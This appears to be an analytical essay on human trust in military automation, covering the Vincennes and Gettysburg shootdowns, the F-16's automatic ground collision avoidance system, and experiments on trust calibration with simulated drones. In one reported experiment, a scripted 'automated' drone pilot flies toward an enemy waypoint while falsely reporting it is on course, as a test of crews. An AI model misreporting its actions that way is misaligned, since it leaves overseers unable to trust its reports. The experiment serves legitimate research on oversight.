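On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The *Vincennes* was one of the first ships to carry Aegis. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew reported a military aircraft that was descending, as an attacker might.

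The usual explanation is stress and expectation. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American warship, the *Stark*, the year before. A crew expecting an attack could easily have interpreted confusing reports as signs of one.

Another explanation concerns the equipment. The large screens in the combat information centre did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. By some accounts, the software had also changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that really was descending, so a sailor who looked up the old number would have got accurate data about the wrong plane.

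These explanations are compatible, since people under attack are more likely to make mistakes when a display makes them do arithmetic, but they suggest different remedies. "Aegis worked correctly" is a judgement about the computer alone. The correct altitude was in the system, but the people deciding whether to fire didn't have it in a form they could use in time.

### The Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the group. The cruiser fired on the carrier's own jets, and a year later the Navy released a heavily redacted, 152-page investigation into how it happened.

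The ship's crew had practiced little with the people they were protecting. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea a few days before the accident. The crew took no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that preceded the shootdown. One strike group official, whom Air Force Times quotes from the investigation, had wanted a joint practice sail of more than two days. The group had worked through a list of events and never had time to find out what did not work and try it another way.

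On the evening of the strikes, Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours. The Houthis then retaliated sooner than the Americans expected, and the strike group reassigned some of its strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. This surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who called up the chain of command to voice concern.

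Several problems then coincided as the jets returned to the carrier. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the cruiser's watch changed and the new operators did not know that its IFF system had malfunctioned. The *Gettysburg* was also landing a helicopter, which required it to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. The E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18F Super Hornets were still in the air, labelled "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

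The *Gettysburg* fired at the first jet at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December, which was early on 22 December in the Red Sea. The jet's two aviators saw the launch and thought the missile was meant for a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, and rescuers later picked them up. About a minute later, a second missile followed another Super Hornet, whose pilot lit the afterburners to outrun it. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and hit the water. AP (2025) reports instead that the ship stopped this missile shortly before impact. The cruiser targeted a third jet but did not fire.

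Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." A military lawyer on the strike group's staff had already noticed friendly symbols on what the *Gettysburg* had identified as a missile. Yet the investigation found that for almost five minutes the staff's battle watch captain, who was following the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold fire. Other ceasefire calls went unheard or were ignored.

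The admiral's staff was supposed to be a safeguard. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes the arrangement in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the investigation came out. The strike group commander exercises "command by negation", which lets subordinates act unless the commander overrules them. This is management by exception with a ship's crew in place of the machine, and here too hesitating has the same effect as consenting. The second launch came only about a minute after the first, but investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

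### A picture with hidden gaps

The *Gettysburg*'s IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. Sailors told investigators that it sometimes showed out-of-date replies, did not display replies in the newest encrypted mode, or failed to match them with data from another tracking network. People on board therefore knew that the equipment was unreliable, but nobody had made sure that the watch on duty knew it was failing at that moment. According to the investigation, quoted in Air Force Times, the watch had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

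An intermittent fault may be more dangerous here than a complete breakdown. Somebody will probably suspect the receiver if no aircraft answers, but when most friendly aircraft show up properly, the one that doesn't looks like an enemy.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all unidentified tracks are friendly and half are missiles, which never reply. If an IFF system misses one friendly reply in 100, a silent track is a missile 99% of the time. If the system misses half of the friendly replies, that falls to 67%, and if it misses all of them, to 50%, the same as for any unidentified track. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will keep acting as if the figure were 99%. Even if its reasoning is sound and its trust suits the equipment as designed, it will be much too ready to fire.

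A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers, and that the Navy had found several risky software faults in Aegis while more than 30 Navy warships were in combat. TWZ reports that the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown and has begun 15 training initiatives. When the investigation came out in December 2025, officials said the software repairs were still under way.

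Eyer's more serious allegation is that the Navy delivered the software with significant faults and did not tell the ship about them. In his account, aircraft position reports from Link 16, encrypted IFF replies and electronic warfare reports all tended to get stuck in the system. One sailor recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but that report got stuck too. Eyer relied on unnamed informants. The investigation later listed defects in both IFF and the Link 16 position reports, which supports part of his account, but published descriptions of the investigation do not establish what the Navy's engineers had told the ship.

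He doesn't excuse the crew. He writes that another operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage, and that the crew mislabelled the jet as a missile when it reappeared. The crew also knew that the ship's separate tracking network, which could have identified the jet, was down, and failed to report this.

### The finding against the captain

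The investigation held Hodges chiefly responsible. It judged the decision to fire wrong given the "totality of information" available, and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025). It also said that the captain had low situational awareness, that the team in the combat information centre could not help restore it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had limited the options.

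These findings are hard to reconcile unless "available" means available somewhere on the ship or in the strike group. A captain can't act on a correct reply on one sailor's console if nobody tells him about it. The stronger argument against Hodges is that a captain could have learned of the defective equipment and the crew's weak proficiency beforehand and acted on both. But people above the captain could have done the same. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote when he signed the report, "I failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the strike group.

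The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention the faulty systems, so a reader of the summary alone would think only people had failed. Eyer had predicted that the Navy would find it easier to blame one captain than to discuss its wider problems. He was only partly right, because the full report documents the equipment failures and the Navy has paid to fix some of them. Hodges left the ship in January 2025, in what Eyer and The Washington Times both describe as a scheduled change of command, not a dismissal.

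In 2003, the Patriot computer labelled the Tornado a hostile missile, and the Patriot crew accepted the label. On the *Gettysburg*, by contrast, the jets appeared as unknown, people decided that they were missiles, and the captain chose to shoot. Investigators did criticise the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, but the crew's mistake was to trust that the picture was complete, rather than to follow a recommendation. A second confirmation before each launch would have done little good if the same gaps in the picture had misled whoever gave it.

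The Navy assumed that sailors would know which of their sensors worked, and that anyone who saw a mistake would object until somebody listened, which it calls "forceful backup". The strike group had been certified in this backup. But according to Task & Purpose, the investigation found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown and did not provide it "as expected, trained on, and certified". Eyer says that the *Gettysburg*'s performance in pre-deployment training would have counted as a failure in the 2000s, and that the Navy certified the ship anyway because it had too few ships. In any case, the Navy could learn little from certification about how sailors would behave with failing equipment, a new watch and a carrier they had barely worked with.

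### Is the Navy's way safer than the Army's?

Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, a CSET report, in November 2024, a month before the *Gettysburg* fired. They argue that the Army and Navy run very similar systems in opposite ways. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and Army training relied on drills. The Navy preferred human decisions, involved more people in them and warned sailors that the equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human. They conclude that an organisation's rules and training can create or reduce automation bias.

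The *Gettysburg* case weakens the contrast, because a Navy crew trusted its equipment too much even though the service supposedly teaches scepticism. The evidence for that scepticism was never very strong either. It included a training manual more than 30 years old, and a manual is a poor guide to what sailors actually doubt during a missile attack at night.

The report's broader argument holds up better. The report used the *Vincennes* to show that the Navy's approach was not safe. Most of the failures around the *Gettysburg* were also organisational: the time apart, the poor handover between watches, and the equipment faults that nobody reported up the chain of command. If anything, the case adds to the evidence that organisations shape how people trust machines.

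It can't show which service has the better method without data on how often, under similar conditions, each service's crews correctly held their fire and how often they missed a real threat. By the time of the shootdown the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, so the *Gettysburg* is one conspicuous failure in a long and mostly successful defence. The two shootdowns also call for nearly opposite corrections. The *Vincennes* crew should have paid more attention to what its system had recorded, while the *Gettysburg* crew should have doubted what its system left out, so telling crews to trust Aegis less would have helped only the *Gettysburg*.

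### A caution from Kuwait

When three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", and early rumours attributed the losses to a Patriot battery. All six aviators survived. A Patriot error would have resembled those of 2003. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* drew a lesson about the danger of AI while the investigation was still pending.

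The Patriot theory lasted about a day. By 3 March, people familiar with the incident had told reporters that ground fire was no longer the leading explanation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal then quoted an unnamed US official as saying that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the jets. A second official said this happened soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026).

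Video that appears genuine supports the same conclusion. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, describes footage of an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E and thinks the weapon was probably a short-range heat-seeking missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that an accidental launch might explain one loss but not three. Janes said the claim that a single Kuwaiti jet was responsible was uncorroborated, and Central Command does not appear to have published a finding since.

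If the reports are right, a pilot within sight of three friendly aircraft shot them all down, and there is no public evidence that automation was involved. People also misidentify aircraft without computers. The "incorrect targeting" case of December 2026 is no clearer. An F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, but Central Command's assessment is only preliminary, and Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is not yet known whether anything hit the jet.

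## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and hands control back to the pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed it over about three decades. Auto GCAS corrects the pilot's mistakes, whereas the Army counted on people to catch the Patriot computer's. Its designers ran flight tests to learn how pilots behave near the ground before deciding when the system should take over.

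### Why warnings were not enough

Controlled flight into terrain is a crash in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Some pilots black out in a hard turn, when acceleration several times that of gravity drains blood from the brain. Others lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget about the ground.

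The Air Force first tried warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at AFRL, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems and that its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning works only if the pilot can hear it, understand it and respond. That assumption failed in some of the emergencies the warnings were for, because the pilot was unconscious.

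For conscious pilots, the problem was unnecessary warnings. A warning must come early enough to leave time to react, so it can easily sound while a pilot is flying low on purpose with the ground in plain sight. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" the warnings or turned the systems off.

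### How the recovery works

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights. In flight, the computer uses satellite and inertial navigation to find the aircraft's position on the map. It then scans the mapped terrain ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance, which produces a simple side-on profile of the ground.

The computer also keeps predicting the path that the F-16 would follow if it began a recovery at that moment. The recovery always consists of rolling until the wings are level, then pulling up at 5 g. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile plus a safety buffer, the autopilot flies the recovery and returns control once the aircraft is clear. Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the automatic recovery approaches. The pilot can interrupt the recovery or add to it. The first pilot the system saved in service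 pulled 7 g and levelled out roughly 1,300 feet higher than the software alone would have.

An incident from 1995 shows how little time a pilot can have to avoid the ground. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes how a fault in an experimental bombing system rolled a test F-16 towards the ground from 500 feet. An early version of the software began a recovery at 420 feet, and the jet bottomed out at 290. The pilot reacted half a second after the software did. Engineers later calculated that a recovery begun half a second later would have taken the jet 475 feet lower, to 185 feet below ground level.

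### Three rules in order of priority

Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a briefing by NASA's project manager, lists the design criteria in order:

1. Do no harm. The software may move the aircraft only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

The system's purpose comes last because, as Suplisson explains, the software can't succeed at the third rule without following the first two. Pilots may switch off a system that gets in their way (the disuse described earlier).

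The first two rules prevent the software from acting in many situations. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), it must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow or at too steep an angle to the airflow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. These exclusions can leave pilots unprotected. In December 2014 an F-16 pilot became disoriented on a landing approach in the Middle East and died in the crash. A pilot whom the system had saved wrote that it might have prevented the accident, but that is uncertain because the system must not start a recovery during landing.

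### Measuring when pilots pull up

Suppose a pilot is diving at a target and intends to pull up in two seconds. If the software pulls up now, it ruins the attack even though the pilot was in no danger. Engineers call this a nuisance activation. After a few of these, the pilot may turn the system off and then have no protection if they black out. But if the software waits too long, even a 5-g pull will not keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

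The software therefore has to act after an alert pilot would have pulled up but before recovery becomes impossible. An automatic recovery can happen in this gap because it doesn't have to allow for human reaction time. Aerodynamics determines when the gap ends, but its start depends on when pilots would pull up, which had to be measured.

Between January and October 1997, test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California flew an F-16 towards the ground and triggered a recovery themselves, with a switch, at the height where they felt comfortable. The switch started the same automatic roll and pull every time, which removed differences in flying technique. If a pilot was comfortable with one run, the next went lower. After each recovery the pilot rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had triggered the recovery earlier or later than they meant to.

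The testers expressed the results as "time available", meaning the seconds left before the standard recovery would no longer clear the ground. The time to impact is longer. The line between a nuisance and an acceptable recovery was 1.5 seconds available. Burns said the team then designed the software to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds available.

Earlier work used height above the ground as the measure. The figures below suggest why time works better. They give the height of an imaginary F-16, diving at 450 knots, above the last point from which the recovery would still succeed.

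| Time available | In a 10° dive | In a 30° dive | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 400 ft | 1,140 ft | An automatic recovery would be a nuisance |
| 1.5 seconds | 200 ft | 570 ft | Test pilots want to recover |
| 0.8 seconds | 105 ft | 305 ft | Earliest automatic recovery |
| 0.25 seconds | 35 ft | 95 ft | Latest automatic recovery |

A fixed margin of 300 feet would be about right in the steeper dive. In the shallow dive, a system with that margin would take control more than two seconds before the last safe moment, while many pilots would still be flying as they intended.

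This single number is a human model, and the designers validated it in a real aircraft with people doing nearly the real task. But the sample was narrow, consisting of several test pilots who knew what the runs were for. A pilot attacking under fire might fly lower than they did. The difference between 1.5 and 0.8 seconds leaves some room for bolder pilots.

Later tests also checked for nuisance activations. In 103 flights that ended in 2010, a modified F-16 made 1,670 automatic recoveries, and the team judged the system free of nuisance activations. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a final flight that included low-level flying among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada. Forty-eight of the test flights covered nine categories of past F-16 accidents, and the team concluded that the software would have saved pilot and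 aircraft in 98% of those accidents. Because the pilots in those accidents flew without the system, the figure doesn't show how pilots would fly with it.

### What pilots thought of it

The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS in late 2014. Pilots can turn it off, so its value depends partly on whether they accept a machine taking the controls. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed 15 test pilots at Edwards who knew the system well, interviewed each for 20 to 60 minutes, and looked for common themes in the transcripts.

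Avoiding false alarms mattered most for the pilots' trust. They did not want an automated system to interfere during a mission, and they became much more accepting once the tests had addressed that worry. Seeing the system work reliably also raised their trust, as did the arrowheads, which let them anticipate a recovery. The recovery itself helped too, because pilots are already trained to make a wings-level 5-g pull.

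These results fit the laboratory research on trust, but 15 test pilots who had watched the system being refined are not typical users. The researchers were also not entirely independent, since Skoog was one of them. AFRL followed up in operational squadrons between 2015 and 2018, using interviews and surveys to study how pilots' trust developed over time. It sampled about 500 F-16 pilots, according to slides on the study published by the National Academies.

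The system's reputation probably helped build trust in the squadrons. A pilot whom it saved over the Mediterranean wrote to the developers that it had "worked as advertised". He or she had known two pilots who died in recent crashes. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions favourable press coverage of an early save in Syria and the researchers' hope for more such articles. News of saves is fair evidence that the system works, but pilots can't learn from it when the system will stay inactive, such as at very low speed.

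Lyons and colleagues also worried that pilots might trust the system too much. A pilot who believes that the software will always step in may fly more aggressively, and could use the arrowheads to judge how much closer to the ground they can go. The design rests on the assumption that pilots will fly just as they did before they had the system. The 1997 tests could not have shown whether this is true, because the pilots in them did not yet depend on the system. Experience with anti-lock brakes is a reason to doubt the assumption.

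### The record so far

In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. One of the 13 was a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn in 2016. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* quotes the student: "The next thing I remember is just waking up and hearing 'recover.'"

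Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system, so the total needs some outside check. For comparison, Suplisson reports that from 2000 to 2013 the US lost 14 pilots and 17 aircraft in F-16 crashes that Auto GCAS could have prevented, or about one pilot a year. The total of 13 pilots saved in about twelve years is close to that rate. If the system had made pilots much more reckless, we would expect more saves. This is weak evidence, because the number of aircraft with the system and the hours they flew also changed, but it's mildly reassuring about the untested assumption.

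Squadrons received the software before it was finished. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the test squadron at Edwards was still testing fixes for problems found in the field. Some F-16s still lack the system. After one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation, and new flight-control software reached the testing stage in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

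The F-35 received the system in 2019, about five years earlier than originally planned, and uses the same basic recovery as the F-16. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites an estimate by the F-35 programme office that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's lifetime.

The US Navy at first decided that automatic recovery wasn't worth the cost. Its F/A-18E/F Super Hornets came with a newer warning system and better displays, and Suplisson noted in 2015 that none had flown into the ground since 2004. So a good warning may prevent more crashes than the F-16's history suggests. By September 2026 the Navy had changed its mind, and Aviation Week reports that it will fit the automatic system to Super Hornets and to Growlers, their electronic-warfare version.

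### How far the example carries

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes Auto GCAS as arguably a successful case of human-autonomy teaming, and notes that it contains no machine learning. The system's task is also unusually easy to define. The ground doesn't move, no deception is involved, practically every pilot wants to avoid a crash, and success is obvious afterwards.

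Most helpfully, the software does not need to distinguish between a blackout, disorientation and distraction, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by the time it intervenes. A Patriot crew's failure to stop an engagement does not similarly show that something is wrong with the crew, because there is no moment by which every competent crew would have acted.

Even a small change to the task can require new measurements. Lyons and colleagues suggest that the acceptable timing is the same for all aircraft once the software accounts for how each one manoeuvres, but Suplisson writes that nobody knows the nuisance boundary for transports, tankers or bombers and that each type would need its own flight tests. A NASA experiment with a small drone partly supports Suplisson's caution. The software caused no nuisance activations when it could turn left or right as well as climb, but several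 highly disruptive ones when it could only climb. A pilot can often turn away from a mountain long after it is too late to climb over it, so software that can only climb has to intervene sooner.

Avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding terrain. Burns's team gave its system for preventing mid-air collisions nine possible manoeuvres, which the aircraft must coordinate over a data link. AFRL later reported that a gap in the operational data link was still delaying a combined system for ground and air collisions.

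Designers of future cockpits also want software to estimate a pilot's mental state. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* warns that a system that abruptly takes control because it infers that the pilot is overloaded may surprise pilots and make them less willing to rely on it afterwards. But if the system takes a long time to confirm its inference, it may be little use to a pilot who is suddenly incapacitated. The nuisance problem is harder to solve here because overload has no equivalent of the 1.5-second threshold, and an overloaded pilot may still be flying well.

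## Experiments on how crews and soldiers come to trust machines

Test pilots came to trust Auto GCAS largely by watching it work, but few military machines have such a simple job or do it so reliably. When a machine makes mistakes more often, an army can try to match users' trust to the machine's capability by training the users or by having the machine display more about what it is doing. Researchers have tried both, mostly with students and simulated drones.

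### Training a drone crew

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, that compared two kinds of training. Thirty crews of three flew a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. In each crew, a navigator planned the route, a photographer took the pictures and a pilot flew the aircraft. The navigators and photographers were volunteers aged 18 to 33 from Arizona State University and the surrounding area. The researchers told them that the pilot was a computer program with limited language, but it was actually a member of the research team who sat in another room and followed a script.

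The crew had to exchange information by text chat for every photograph. The navigator told the pilot about the target and any limits on speed or height, the pilot and photographer agreed on settings that suited the camera, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good.

Ten crews received each type of training, which took a little over an hour:

- Control training covered the basic tasks.
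- Coordination training encouraged people to pass on information before anyone asked for it. In the practice mission the pilot set an example, sending or requesting information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The researchers hoped that the others would pick up the habit, an effect called entrainment.
- Calibration training warned people that the program was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that they would need to be persistent with it. In the practice mission the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher told the crew to send the message again.

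Each crew then flew five 40-minute missions. The first went smoothly, and each of the others included two failures. Some were equipment failures. The photographer might, for instance, lose all flight data or be unable to message the pilot, so the crew had to pass information through someone else. Others were failures of the pilot, which misunderstood messages or, in a simulated hijacking, flew towards an enemy waypoint while reporting that it was on course.

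The researchers expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the pilot's failures. Neither did.

| Outcome | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming equipment failures | Same as control | Same as control |
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | Better than control | No better than control |
| Speed in photographing targets | Better than control | No clear difference from control |
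| Sharing information unprompted | More than both other groups | Same as control |
| Final agreement with "I trusted the pilot" | No clear difference from control | Higher than both other groups |
| Longer trust questionnaire | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Calibration training changed one answer about trust and none of the measures of performance. Coordination training, which did not mention trust, helped crews cope when their supposedly automated pilot went wrong. Johnson and colleagues point out that only the pilot could steer the drone, so the others had to keep working with it or give up. Well-calibrated trust is most useful to people who have another option, as a Patriot crew does when it can hold its fire. When the pilot was confused, crews needed to keep sending it accurate information, which the coordination-trained crews were used to doing. Equipment failures required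 crews to find new routes for information, and neither kind of training gave them practice at that.

It is also doubtful that the calibration training calibrated anyone's trust. Trust among the crews who received it stayed about level through the failures and ended higher than in the other groups. But all the crews experienced the same failures, and nobody measured how much trust the pilot deserved, so the crews that lost trust may have been the ones who judged it correctly.

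With ten crews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed real effects, as its authors acknowledge. The result for speed may be weaker than it looks, because the analysis appears to have treated each target as an independent observation, although only 30 crews were trained.

### When a person plays the machine

In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person plays the machine. This let the researchers make the pilot fail on schedule, in the same way for every crew, without first building software that could do the job. The experiment tested real people with a machine whose behavior was assumed. A script includes only the failures that somebody thought of, so it can't show how people would react to the stranger mistakes of real software.

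The coordination training is especially vulnerable to this problem because it needs a machine that anticipates what its teammates want to know. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in the same simulator in which an autonomous agent communicated poorly and the people working with it seemed to share less information as a result. A current language model would probably communicate much better, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out whether crews picked up its habits.

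Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues (2020) used the same method in *This is my robot* to test whether infantry Marines at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, would trust a robot more if they had trained it themselves. Forty Marines, from lance corporals to sergeants, first played a video game. Some believed they were teaching a small ground robot how to behave, and the others learned what an off-the-shelf robot could do. A real robot then scouted a courtyard and a building while the Marine did a counting task that stood in for a squad leader's other work. In both groups, a researcher secretly drove the robot. For the Marines who had "trained" it, the driver imitated the habits they had shown in the game.

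Before the robot set off, each Marine chose between remote control and autonomous mode. Twelve of the 19 who had trained their robot chose autonomous mode, compared with nine of the other 21. With so few people, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Bad weather ended the study early, and the researchers would have needed about 80 to 100 Marines in each group to detect the gap reliably. The two groups gave similar answers to a trust questionnaire and glanced at the robot's camera feed equally often, about 37 times each. But the Marines who trained their robot spent about 28% longer on the game, so they may have cared more about the result.

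Marines who asked for remote control were told that it was broken, and had to use autonomous mode. That could have lowered their trust in the robot before it moved. The Marines also had little to lose if the robot failed. Yurkovich and colleagues recommend that a later experiment put participants in a more vulnerable position, since vulnerability is part of the definition of trust.

### Showing the machine's reasons

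Agent transparency means showing users what a machine is trying to do and why. A common scheme has three levels. The first shows the machine's purpose and intentions, the second adds the reasons for its advice, and the third adds the predicted result of following that advice. Designers may also show how uncertain the machine is.

Transparency has produced good results in experiments where one person manages several uncrewed vehicles, including work by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) write in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that it has generally helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice, usually without slowing them down or adding to their workload. The least transparent displays have done so badly that *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate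 the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* left them out and compared only medium and high transparency.

Tatasciore's team, which included Australian defence scientists, then ran an experiment that shows how such a benefit can mislead. In each of 150 missions, 73 students chose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could spot them. A program called the Recommender suggested one, and was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. The fuller display also showed its calculations, including any rain or other conditions it had taken into account. If the Recommender had overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so a careful student could catch the mistake.

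With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice 92% of the time, up from 88%. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and if anything slightly worse. A standard analysis measured their ability to tell good advice from bad (sensitivity) separately from their general leaning towards agreement (bias). It found that the explanations had changed only the bias, making students more inclined to agree.

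An overall accuracy score can hide this. In 100 missions the Recommender is right 80 times, so students who accept its correct advice 4 percentage points more often gain about three missions. To cancel that gain, they would have to reject its wrong advice, in the other 20 missions, 16 percentage points less often. The more reliable a machine is, the more a display can improve the average score just by getting people to agree with the machine. In a Patriot van, the few cases of wrong advice might include advice about a friendly jet.

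The researchers had also hoped people would pay more attention to explanations they had asked for. When students could choose their display for each mission, they picked the fuller one 39% of the time, mainly for missions they thought were hard. Some never picked it. Students were no more accurate with the choice than with the fuller display, and they rated their workload higher. The stakes did not affect what they chose, although a wrong answer on a "high-risk" mission cost them more of their bonus.

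In a second experiment with 88 students, closer in design to the team's earlier studies, the fuller display again produced no overall gain in accuracy, though students decided faster. But when the team pooled these results with its earlier experiments on the same task, the fuller display improved accuracy, saved time, lowered workload and raised trust. Transparency probably helps with this task, but the benefit is small enough to disappear in a single experiment and may not include the skill that matters most when the machine is wrong.

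Other experiments have found different effects. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* cites a study with a simulated drone swarm in which trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on transparency made them better at rejecting its mistakes, which is the result designers hope for. The kind of information also matters. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that explanations helped people use a recommender that was right 75% of the time, but that displaying its confidence did not.

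Knowing exactly how reliable a machine is may not be enough to help people use it better. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a report on research for the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. The students could look at a photograph before accepting a drone's label. For some students, one drone was right only 70% of the time and the other three were perfect. Those who did not know this trusted all four about equally, so the bad drone lowered their trust in the good ones. Others learned each drone's accuracy in advance and got feedback after every answer. Their trust ratings matched the drones' accuracy much better, which is good trust resolution, but Shaw concludes that this did not lead to better performance. Knowing which drone to doubt did not ensure that students made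 good use of the photographs.

### What a trust questionnaire measures

In a typical questionnaire, people rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree with statements such as "I believe the Recommender is a competent performer". Some questionnaires have a single question and others more than a dozen. The questions may be about whether the machine is able, honest or well-meaning, or how often the user expects it to work. People can answer these questions differently. In the drone-crew experiment, the single statement about trusting the pilot showed an effect of training, but eight questions about its ability, integrity and benevolence did not.

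People's answers to trust questionnaires can also differ from their behaviour. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* that most questionnaires measure what people believe about a machine, whereas their actions also depend on the risk they see and their confidence in their own skill. In addition, researchers usually hand out the questionnaire at the end of a session, by which time trust may have changed several times.

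To address this, the researchers asked people about their trust during the task. Twenty-eight people, eleven of whom had served in the military, directed four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. The computer suggested flight paths, and the quality of its suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Participants could press a key at any time to raise or lower a trust rating from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each person's latest rating with whether they next accepted the suggestions unread, rejected them unread, or checked them first.

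The trust ratings tracked behaviour modestly. People checked the suggestions about 81% of the time and accepted them blindly in only 23 of 841 cases, so there was little blind trust to study. Hartzler and colleagues suspect that the task left people enough spare time to check nearly everything. First impressions lasted, with participants rejecting more good suggestions in missions that had begun with poor ones. Trust ratings had no meaningful relationship with how well the missions went. People also tended to ignore the prompt to update their rating until a researcher reminded them, which would be a problem in combat.

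To learn whether a team will make good decisions, it is better to record the decisions. The most useful figures are how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. The Recommender experiment shows why the two should be kept separate. Experiments on whether people accept AI target identifications, discussed later, can use the same figures. It is also useful to record whether people check advice before acting on it, because someone who accepts good advice without reading it is right partly by luck.

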